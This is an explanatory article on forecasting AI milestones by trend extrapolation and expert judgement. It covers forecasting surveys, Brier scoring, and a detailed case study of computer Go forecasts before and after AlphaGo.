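# Trend extrapolation and expert judgement in forecasting AI milestones

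## What is being forecast, and the two ways of doing it

Forecasting AI milestones means estimating when an AI system will first reach a stated level of performance. That level may be a score on a test, a win over a human champion, or the ability to do work that only trained people could do before. The two main methods are to extend the trend in past scores to that level and to ask people who know the field.

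Forecasts of the same AI milestone can differ by years. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments to study how well people predict, asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2030 among experts, 2037 among the public, and 2028 among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. When the survey opened, the best measured model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert about an hour and a half.

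### Three kinds of target

For the eight-hour question, forecasters predicted when a model would reach a fixed score. The institute also had them predict the score at a fixed date, by estimating how long a task the best model would manage, at 80% success, by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The public's forecast was only half an hour below the superforecasters', although its date for the eight-hour question was nine years later. Over eight months, even people who expect very different rates of progress make similar forecasts.

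A trend line can be used to forecast both the score on a given date and the date a given score will be reached, but how far an error in the score shifts the date depends on the rate of progress. If a forecast is six points too low, the date will be off by three years on a test where the best score rises two points a year, but by less than four months where it rises twenty points a year. Fast progress makes dates easier to forecast accurately, but it makes scores harder to forecast.

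Other milestones have no agreed test, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual example. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No benchmark measures that, so the question will be settled by whether most of the survey's panel one day agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. But a footnote to the same article describes AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

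Forecasters can't build a track record on an event that happens only once, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends scoring them on questions with checkable answers six to 24 months out. Extrapolating a trend to AGI has a further difficulty, because someone must first argue that a certain score on a certain test amounts to AGI.

### Drawing a line and weighing reasons

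Trend extrapolation means fitting a simple curve to past scores and extending it, with no judgement about causes. The forecaster picks a measure, lists the scores with their dates, picks a type of curve, and finds the date when the extended curve reaches the milestone, called the crossing date. Anyone who uses the same scores and type of curve gets the same answer.

Before doing the arithmetic, a forecaster has to choose what to measure and which curve to fit. The eight-hour question uses the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the growth of this number with an exponential curve because a straight line fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse. It also rejects an S-shaped curve because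 METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and without such a sign, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The forecaster also has to choose which years to take the trend from, and no formula settles that choice. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's figures for 2026, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and now grow about tenfold a year. Going from an hour and a half to eight hours requires growth by a factor of 5.3. Counting from the opening of the survey, horizons would reach eight hours in October 2027 at the threefold rate and in January 2027 at the tenfold rate. Both dates are earlier than the median of any of the three groups, but they are nine months apart.

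Expert judgement is a forecast that a knowledgeable person makes by weighing reasons, without a fixed formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* records how one such person, Dan Mayland, estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes, and no series of scores tracks progress towards solving one.

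Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2%, because Clay accepts a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication. He then considered the history of the problems, which had been around for roughly a century on average and of which mathematicians had solved one. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from a solution. Mayland had to decide how far to believe this remark, which he named as the biggest single influence on his forecast. He ended at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030, and Mayland suspected that some of the other forecasters had never seen Hassabis's remark.

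The question's exact wording matters a great deal, both to the forecast and to how it is scored. Under the two-year rule, a proof published in 2026 could not count before 2028, however quickly mathematicians accepted it. If an AI found such a proof, Mayland's 2% for 2027 would still score almost perfectly, although most readers would say the event had already happened. Metaculus (2024), a website that pools predictions, instead asks when an AI working independently will settle one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

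Many real forecasts mix the two methods. Mayland also estimated what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide. He read about Waymo, compared how earlier technologies had spread, considered possible problems with factories and regulators, and imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong and asked why. He forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The share at the end of 2024 was 0.27%, and doubling that every year gives 2.16% and 17.28%, so his forecast was a pure trend extrapolation, and he used his judgement to decide to trust the trend. The median expert expected much faster growth, to 7.3% in 2027.

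Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, departed from the trend. In January 2026 she predicted how long a task AI models would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up recently (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A fair comparison of the two methods would use somewhat less than 20 hours as the trend forecast and 24 hours as the judgement forecast, which is possible only because she recorded both.

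### Whose judgement

Who "the median expert" is depends on whom the organisers invited. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project that all the surveys above belong to. Its 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, so more than half did not build or study AI systems for a living. The four groups still made similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant.

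Most of the panel's 60 superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The questions were about geopolitics, so their record is not direct evidence of how well they forecast AI. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the criteria for the label vary between studies, and that recent work on AI forecasting uses "superforecaster level" for the accuracy of a group's pooled prediction, which is a higher bar than the typical member's accuracy.

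Murphy and colleagues drew the 1,400 members of the public largely from people who had worked hard in earlier studies, then weighted their answers to match the US population. All three groups saw background information and, where they existed, past figures for each question. Even the least expert respondents could therefore start from a trend, which blurs the line between the two methods a little further.

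Studies usually summarise a group's forecasts by their median, the middle answer when all are put in order, because an average can't be calculated if someone answers "never". In 1989 David Levy, a chess player and writer on computer chess, asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. According to *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay of about 2013 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 13 people named years from 1992 to 1995, one correctly named 1997, 28 named years from 1998 to 2056, and one said never. The median answer falls somewhere between 1998 and 2009.

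### Records, ratings and the no-change forecast

A milestone is reached when the first system achieves it, so forecasters track the state of the art, which is the best score any system has reached by a given date. This record never falls, and it jumps when a new model beats it. On May 8, 2026, while the institute's survey was still open, METR added one model that raised the 80% record from an hour and a half to 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record also depends on which models are tested and when the results are reported. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, since it skips some releases and reports others late.

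The no-change forecast is that a quantity will stay where it is now. It is a good yardstick because a method that cannot beat it has added nothing. For the question about the end of 2026, it would have been an hour and a half. For a yes-or-no question about a new event, it is that the event will not happen. The no-change forecast for a record that only rises can be exactly right or too low, but never too high, and it becomes easier to beat the faster the field moves.

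Games call for a different scale, since a program that plays Go or chess has no percentage of right answers. Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, place players on a scale where only the differences matter. A player with a lead of D points can expect to win this share of games, counting a draw as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76, or about three wins in four games, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten games in eleven. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain points. Unlike a percentage, the scale has no upper limit, so a trend line through the ratings of successive programs can keep rising. A forecaster could plot the ratings of Go programs and estimate when the line would reach those of the best professionals, one of whom AlphaGo beat in 2016.

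But the rating a program needs to "beat the champion" depends on how the milestone is worded, and the wording can move the milestone's date by years. By the formula, a program 200 points weaker than the champion has about a 75% chance of winning at least one game out of five, but only about a 9% chance of winning the five-game match.

### Keeping score

The error in a forecast is measured in points for a score and in years for a date. Errors are harder to judge when the quantity grows exponentially. If someone predicts 24 hours and the actual value is 48, the forecast is one doubling too low. If the quantity doubles every six months, the forecast is six months behind, which sounds like a much smaller error than 24 hours.

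When a milestone arrives, the error in every forecast of its date can be measured. Until then, only forecasts whose dates have passed are known to be wrong, and a forecast of 2060 cannot yet be scored. A tally of milestones that have already happened therefore over-represents the ones that came early, and it makes forecasters as a group look more prone to predicting dates that are too late than they really are.

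Probabilities call for the Brier score, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, give as (f − o)². Here f is the probability that the forecaster stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always earns 0.25. In a tournament held in 2022, participants gave the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. With the group figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the sums are:

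Superforecasters, who gave 2.3%: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955  
Domain experts, who gave 8.6%: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

If AI had failed, the scores would have been 0.001 and 0.007. The superforecasters' extra caution would then have improved their score by less than 0.01, but it worsened their score by 0.12 when AI succeeded.

Over many questions, the averages are far lower and closer together. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, gives 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast on one set of questions and 0.145 for the public's. Using the mean instead of the median made the superforecasters' score only slightly worse, at 0.112, but raised the public's to 0.159, presumably because a few wild guesses shift a mean more than a median.

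A score of 0.955 is weaker evidence against a forecaster than it looks. Someone who gives 2.3% to each of a long list of unrelated events should see about one in 43 of them happen, so one such event is not enough to distinguish an overcautious forecaster from a sound one who was unlucky. The result does favor the experts' forecast over the superforecasters'. The gold medal was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' figure, which is about as much evidence as calling two coin tosses correctly.

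People also remember milestones that surprised experts longer than those that arrived on schedule. But in the same tournament, the superforecasters gave low probabilities to the results that AI systems later achieved on three other benchmarks, and four misses in one direction are harder to attribute to luck. Still, language models improved faster than expected at many tasks at once, so the four results are stronger evidence than one test but much weaker than four independent tests.

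## Computer Go before 2016: what the trend and the experts said

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. One extrapolation missed the date by 24 years, while two experts gave deadlines that AlphaGo met. The usual account is therefore only partly true in saying that the trend in earlier programs' strength had pointed to about that date and that the experts expected to wait another ten years.

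### Why the methods that won at chess failed at Go

A chess program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on, and then scores the position at the end of each sequence. Both steps are much harder in Go. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) puts the number of possible moves per turn at roughly 40 in chess and more than 250 in Go. With those numbers, looking four moves ahead means checking about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

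Scoring the final positions is the bigger problem. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a group of them is worth something only if the opponent can't capture it, which may not be clear until many moves later. Programmers in the 1980s and 1990s therefore wrote knowledge of the game into their programs by hand. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power had almost no effect on how well these programs played from about 2000 to 2006.

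### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur Go players start at about 30 kyu and progress to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. A forecaster can therefore estimate a program's rank from the handicap it needs to beat a human of known rank.

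Comparing programs with professionals requires converting between amateur and professional grades, and there is no official conversion. On computer-go.info, a 1-dan professional counts as a 6⅓-dan amateur and each further professional grade adds a third of a stone, so a 9-dan professional counts as a 9-dan amateur. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½ stones.

The resulting estimates can be very rough. In 1997 three trainee professionals from Taiwan, each about amateur 6 dan, gave the leading program, Handtalk, an 11-stone handicap. Two of them lost, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu. But according to Boylston Chess Club (2008), Janice Kim, a 1-dan professional, beat Handtalk the same year after giving it 25 stones, which by the same conversion makes the program weaker than 19 kyu. The encyclopedia article *Computer Go* notes that players who knew a program's weaknesses could give it much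 larger handicaps than typical players could and still win, which may explain part of the difference.

### Monte Carlo tree search and the new slope

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, a French programmer, won a tournament with Crazy Stone, a program that avoided the scoring problem. His method, Monte Carlo tree search, estimates how good a position is by playing it out to the end many times with random legal moves for both sides. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, random games end in a win 73% of the time after move A and 54% of the time after move B, so the program picks A without analysing why it is good.

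The tree determines which moves the program explores most. After each random game, the program updates the win rate of every position along the path it followed through the tree and adds one new position. It plays more random games from the branches that have done well, but occasionally tries those it has explored less. When time runs out, it picks the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest win rate, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is better evidence than seven wins in ten.

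Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, describes progress before 2006 as a snail's pace and says that with the new method the strength of a Go program rose with its hardware for the first time. This gave forecasters a link between computing power and playing strength that they had lacked. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that doubling the computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, enough for a program to beat the same program running on half the power about 65% of the time, though each further doubling added less.

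On August 7, 2008, the program MoGo, running on 800 processors, beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. Kim won two other games that day and judged the program to be 2 or 3 dan, according to The Technium (2008). A rival program, Zen, then climbed the rankings of KGS, an online server where programs play against people. Ball (2012), in *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, lists its ranks:

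| Year | Zen's rank on KGS |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 dan |
| 2010 | 3 dan |
| 2011 | 4 dan |
| 2012 | 5 dan |

To show how strong 5 dan is, Ball counted 105 players of 6 dan or above in rated American games in 2011. The ranks in this series also depend on the time limit. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), yoyoma reported that Zen was already at 5 dan in games with 15 seconds per move, and that such programs were typically about one stone weaker in slower games.

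Grace estimated that Go programs improved by an average of about one stone a year over three decades, but the gains came unevenly. In the Ing Challenge, an annual match between the best program and young trainees, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and stayed the same for three years in another period.

In 1997 John Tromp, an academic and an amateur Go player of about 1 dan, offered to bet that no computer would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Darren Cook, a computer Go enthusiast, took the bet for $1,000. Cook waited until 2010 and chose the program Many Faces of Go, which lost 4–0. In January 2012 Tromp played another program, Zen, and lost 3–1, so his judgement in 1997 had been right by only about a year. The terms of the bet also helped him, because according to yoyoma the cluster of computers behind Zen's best rank was too expensive to qualify.

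### The forecasts and their dates

In 1997, after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, the New York Times wrote that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. Wei quotes this prediction in *Notch one more for computers*, which also reports that Crazy Stone, given a four-stone handicap, had defeated a former Japanese champion.

Feng-Hsiung Hsu had been the chief engineer of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won that chess match. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he forecast that a Go machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years, by the same brute-force search. He started with how much faster than Deep Blue it would have to be. Two standard tricks for dropping unpromising branches early, alpha-beta pruning and null-move pruning, would together cut the effective number of choices per turn to the fourth root of the real number.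 The fourth root of 250 is about 4, so a search 12 moves deep would take no more positions in Go than Deep Blue had needed in chess. But working out which stones were safe at the end of each branch might take another 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. At worst, then, the machine had to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue, and Hsu got there in three steps:

- One modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue.
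- A machine with 480 such chips would be another 100 times as fast.
- Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would add another factor of 100 in ten years.

Hsu assumed a doubling every 18 months to get the hundredfold gain in the last step. He also assumed that the best Go players calculate about as deeply as the best chess players.

Go programmers disliked the method. Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, passed the article to their mailing list. Several members had already tried null-move pruning in Go, and Erik van der Werf had found that it shrank the search but consistently made the program play worse. Hsu also had a hunch that Monte Carlo methods would not matter much in beating the best humans on the full board. One member replied that Hsu "loses credibility with this statement", but another thought the hunch was sound.

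Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, based a forecast on how the new method improved with computing power. In August 2008, after MoGo beat Kim, one of MoGo's programmers told Hearn that the program won 63% of games against a copy with half the computing power. Hearn took doubling the power to be worth half a stone, so a full stone needed four times the power, which would take four years if computers doubled in speed every two years. Kim thought that a game with an eight-stone handicap would be hard. At four years per stone, eight stones would take 32 years, so MoGo's successors would catch up with Kim in 2040. This surprised Hearn, who found ten years "intuitively reasonable", and he guessed that better algorithms might bring the date forward by a decade.

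The extrapolation that people cite in favour of trend lines came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya. Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that Yamashita extended the trend as it stood in 2011 and got a crossing date of 2015. Brundage gives neither the data points nor the type of curve. He calls the forecast one year off in the essay, which is dated March 8, 2016, the day before AlphaGo's first game against Lee. The 2015 date was exactly right for a win over at least one professional.

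Coulom's is the best-known forecast that proved wrong. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a 9-dan professional, with four handicap stones. When a WIRED reporter asked Coulom how long it would take a machine to win without a handicap, he said "I think maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions (*The Mystery of Go*, 2014, a blog post that reprints part of the WIRED article). Schaeffer and colleagues, writing a few months later, gave no date. They said that progress had been slower over the past few years but that programs would eventually play as well as the best humans.

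In 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, when a program would play Go better than any human. Bowling said it would take five years at most.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date implied | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | by 2017 | hardware, with brute-force search |
| Hearn | 2008 | 2040 | hardware, with Monte Carlo search |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | trend in programs' strength |
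| Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | judgement |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 2014 | none | judgement |
| Bowling | 2015 | by 2020 | judgement |

The dates are not quite comparable. Hsu and Bowling gave deadlines, which are easier to meet than a best guess, because "at most five years" is right whether the event takes one year or five. Coulom meant a win without a handicap, while Bowling meant play beyond any human. Bowling's answer also comes from Brundage's memory of a conversation. Brundage published it after AlphaGo had beaten its first professional, when people had more reason to remember the forecasts that had done well.

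Bowling also had evidence that Coulom lacked. In December 2014 two teams published neural networks that had learned to predict the moves of strong human players. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the network of Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey won 86% of its games against GNU Go, an older program, without looking ahead. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), by a team that included two future members of the AlphaGo project, reported 97.2%. Yamashita wrote "Incredible!" on the programmers' mailing list, but was puzzled that adding search to the network improved it so little. MIT Technology Review ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. These results had not yet affected programs' ranks on KGS, so someone who only extrapolated the trend in ranks would have missed them.

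Other people saw the same papers, or the idea behind them, and did not expect much. In May 2014 a reader commenting on *The Mystery of Go* asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), but thought this would not match the best programs. AlphaGo later used something close to this approach. Martin Müller, who had co-written the 2014 article, covered the new networks in a talk (Mueller, 2015) and listed ideas for making progress, but warned that there was no broad consensus on them. In the forum thread *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (2015), one player guessed in June, less than four months before AlphaGo first beat a professional, that computers would reach 9 dan in 2030 if a breakthrough came soon and in 2100 if not.

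### Drawing the line in 2005, 2011 and 2014

A trend forecaster working in another year would have had different ranks to extend. To fit a line, put the amateur ranks on one scale, with 5 dan as 5, 1 dan as 1, 1 kyu as 0 and 2 kyu as −1. Zen's ranks for 2009 to 2011 are then 1, 3 and 4. The straight line that fits them best rises 1.5 ranks a year and passes through 2.67 in 2010. It reaches the level of a 9-dan professional, at 9 on this scale, after

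(9 − 2.67) / 1.5 = 4.2 years

which is early in 2014. With Zen's rank of 5 dan in fast games as the 2011 figure, it gets there in 2013.

Drawing the trend line as of 2014 requires adding points for 2013 and 2014. Crazy Stone beat 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap in both years, and Zen lost to the same two players with the same handicap. These results suggest a strength of about 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 in both years. The best-fit line rises 0.89 ranks a year through all six points, but only 0.25 through the last three.

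No series as good as Zen's exists for 2005, so the numbers are partly assumed. If the best program improved from 6 kyu in 1997 to 5 kyu in 2005, which fits the snail's pace Pascutto described, it gained an eighth of a rank a year. A forecaster could extend that rate or assume a return to the pace of the 1990s, which Grace puts at a little under a stone a year in the Ing Challenge. The table below rounds this up to a full stone.

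The results also depend on how professional ranks are converted. The scale used so far puts Kim, an 8-dan professional, at 8⅔. But Kim judged MoGo to be 2 or 3 dan, and MoGo needed a nine-stone handicap to win. If both the rating and the handicap are right, Kim was at about 2.5 + 8.5 = 11. The last column shows when each line reaches 11.

| Line drawn in | Based on | Ranks per year | 1-dan professional (6⅓) | 9-dan professional (9) | Top professional if at 11 |
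|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1997–2005 | 0.125 | 2088 | 2109 | 2125 |
| 2005 | pace of the 1990s | 1 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 |
| 2011 | 2009–2011 | 1.5 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
| 2014 | 2009–2014 | 0.89 | 2014 | 2017 | 2019 |
| 2014 | 2012–2014 | 0.25 | 2017 | 2028 | 2036 |

The 2011 line does well with either conversion, and Yamashita's predicted date of 2015 falls between the two dates the line gives for a top professional. A forecaster in 2014 had to decide whether the slowdown since 2012 was real. Extrapolating from all six years gives 2017, and extrapolating from the last three gives 2028. Coulom's "maybe ten years" falls between them, so his forecast looks more like a reasonable reading of the most recent part of the trend than a failure to see the trend.

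The two trend lines extrapolated from 2005 give dates 91 years apart for a program reaching 9-dan professional strength, and the later date is consistent with the New York Times forecast. The earlier date is the better one, but it assumes that progress would speed up again, and the ranks programs held in 2005 gave no reason to expect that. Pascutto says that in 2006 programs were so far behind the human champions that nobody would have plotted hardware speed against playing strength, as Hsu had once done for chess.

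The choice of conversion moves the crossing date by only about a year when programs gain 1.5 ranks a year, but by eight years when they gain a quarter of a rank a year. Uncertainty about how strong professionals are therefore has little effect on the forecast while progress is fast.

### AlphaGo's three matches

AlphaGo first played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, behind closed doors in London on October 5–9, 2015, and won 5–0. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo* on January 27, 2016, as the first win by a program over a professional. Brundage adds that Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with less time per move. According to computer-go.info, AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs for the match.

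AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. A policy network suggested promising moves, so the program could skip most others, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million moves from human games and then improved it by having versions of it play each other.

A 2-dan professional is well below the top rank of 9-dan, by about 2⅓ ranks on the conversion above. AlphaGo next played Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016, and won 4–1. It ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google had designed for neural networks. In May 2017 a newer version, which needed only four TPUs in a single machine, won all three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, partly because a version released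 that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Measured against that date, Yamashita's forecast was two years too early and Hsu's deadline was just met.

Before the Lee match, Brundage extrapolated AlphaGo's playing strength from its hardware. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different numbers of processors, with two seconds of thinking time per move. Its Elo rating rose from around 2,200 with one GPU to well over 3,000 with 280. Brundage extended this relationship to about five minutes per move, roughly what AlphaGo would have against Lee, and found that the extra thinking time alone might raise its rating to about 3,500, Lee's level.

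He noted that this assumes steady returns to hardware, which earlier Go programs had not shown. The forecast left some room for smaller returns, though. Going from two seconds to five minutes is a 150-fold increase, or about seven doublings. AlphaGo needed fewer than 500 more points, so about 70 per doubling would be enough, and in the tests it had gained around 100 each time the number of GPUs doubled. AlphaGo's win is consistent with the forecast but is not a clean test of it, because DeepMind had also been improving the program since October.

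### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called it a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. He took it as evidence that new algorithms can cause sudden jumps. If so, AlphaGo was a discontinuity, meaning a jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. He credited the observation to DeepMind's researchers, but Silver and Hassabis had written that experts predicted it would take at least another ten years. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* likewise says that many had predicted at least ten more years. Both are reports of what people expected, and AlphaGo could have come much sooner than people expected without departing from the trend.

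Brundage doubted that the experts had agreed. He knew of no rigorous poll on the future of computer Go, and he and others had said before the announcement that Coulom was too pessimistic. According to Alex Champandard, specialists in game AI at a meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that a serious effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

Brundage mainly argued that a fair comparison has to account for the resources DeepMind used. Most Go programs came from one or two people or a university group, while AlphaGo came from a team of 15 to 20. It learned from a large collection of games on KGS. It also had far more hardware. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and the only one he knew for certain used GPUs was a Facebook program with 64 GPUs and 8 CPUs. The largest version of AlphaGo had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The smallest version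 DeepMind tested, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen.

Other Go programs had also improved. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly thanks to neural networks, and Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported strength, but might not have been ahead at all after adjusting for effort, data and hardware.

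The adjustment helps explain the jump, but it would have been of little use to a forecaster in 2014, who could not have known how many people and processors Google would assign to Go. Hardware also can't explain the whole jump. Silver and Hassabis, and also Brundage, report that AlphaGo's policy network could beat the best existing programs, which examined enormous numbers of positions, without searching at all.

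Handicap games give a rough idea of the size of the jump. AlphaGo on a single machine beat the other leading programs even when they started with four free moves, so it was at least 3.5 ranks stronger. That is four years of progress at the 2009 to 2014 average of 0.89 ranks a year, or 14 years at the 2012 to 2014 rate of 0.25. Brundage's "few years" and Yudkowsky's "at least a decade" are therefore compatible with the same jump, and the disagreement is about which earlier years count as the trend. Counting the 7-dan version of Zen as the previous record would shrink the jump by about 1.5 ranks to two, or between two and eight years of progress.

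Ratings from games between programs don't settle the matter either. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, plotted the best ratings on a server where programs play each other and saw slow progress from 2006 to 2012, then a big jump in 2016 with deep learning. But the server was down from 2012 to 2015, so the graph can't show how much of the gain came gradually during those years. The description of slow progress up to 2012 also seems at odds with Yamashita's own 2011 extrapolation, which put the crossing date only four years away.

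### Right dates and wrong reasons

Hsu's ten-year forecast came true, although he was wrong about almost every part of the method. He expected a program to need up to a million times Deep Blue's speed, but AlphaGo looked at thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. It also used the Monte Carlo search that he had dismissed. He was right that computers would be fast enough within ten years for a program to beat a top player, but anyone who trusted his date because of his argument was right by luck.

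Hearn's forecasts count against the view that Go vindicated trend lines. In one message he gave an extrapolation, which pointed to 2040, and an intuition of about ten years, which pointed to 2018. The intuition was off by two years and the extrapolation by 24. It is fairly clear that the extrapolation was so far off because he extended the growth in computing power but held the algorithm fixed. Grace later estimated that hardware accounted for around half of the progress in Go. If Hearn had assumed that better algorithms would contribute as much as hardware, his extrapolation would have shrunk from 32 years to 16 and pointed to 2024, the same date as Coulom's.

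A trend line drawn through the ranks of past programs automatically includes both kinds of progress, which is a good reason to prefer it to Hearn's calculation, but this does not make it reliable. Yamashita drew his line after three years of rapid gains. Three years later, the same method could have given any date from 2017 to 2028, depending on how much weight the forecaster gave to a slowdown that neural networks were about to end.

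## The case for extrapolating the trend

People who favour trend extrapolation have better reasons than the success of Yamashita's line for Go, which came within a year or two of the event. They can extend a trend without knowing why scores rise. Records improve because researchers find better algorithms, companies buy more chips, engineers fix bugs and people collect more data. Nobody can forecast each of these and then work out their joint effect, but past scores already reflect all of them. Hearn's forecast for Go, which was off by 24 years, shows the risk of extrapolating only one of them.

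Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue for extrapolating trends in technology generally. They accept that particular circumstances explain why a technology's cost rose or fell in a given year, but they found long-run trends steady enough to forecast without knowing those circumstances. They point out that experts often share the same information, follow one another, or have a stake in the answer. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using extrapolation and expert judgement side by side.

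A formula also gives the same weight to the same evidence every time. An expert who has just seen an impressive demonstration may unknowingly give it more weight than she gave the last one. Anyone can also test a formula by running it on the data available in 1993 and comparing the forecast with what happened. Experts can't be tested this way because they already know what has happened since 1993.

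### From a list of scores to a date

A forecaster first chooses a series of record scores, ideally taken at regular intervals on one test under constant conditions, and then a scale on which progress follows a roughly straight line. Elo ratings usually need no conversion. For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as computing power or a time horizon, the forecaster takes the logarithm. If the quantity doubles every year, its logarithm to base 2 rises by one a year.

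Percentages need a different conversion because they can't pass 100. The usual one is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes 3. A system that starts at 50% and gains one unit a year gains 23 percentage points in the first year, 15 in the second and 7 in the third. A straight line through the first two percentages would give 96% after two years and an impossible 119% after three.

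The forecast depends on the scale used to measure progress. Grace warns that progress which is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other. In machine translation, for example, gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk, but a point gained at 90% arguably makes the software more useful than a point gained at 30%. A forecaster who tries several scales and keeps the one that gives the most plausible date is still using judgement.

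On the chosen scale, the forecaster fits a straight line, score = a + b × t. Here t is time in years, a is the height of the line at the start and b is its slope. The standard way of fitting, least squares, picks the a and b that make the squared gaps between the line and the scores as small as possible in total. The crossing date is then

t = (threshold − a) / b

### Chess ratings from 1984 to 2006

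Computer chess has one of the longest series of this kind. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another on standard hardware and published their Elo ratings. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts treats the best rating at the end of each year as a linear trend. It found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years and came partly from a change of hardware.

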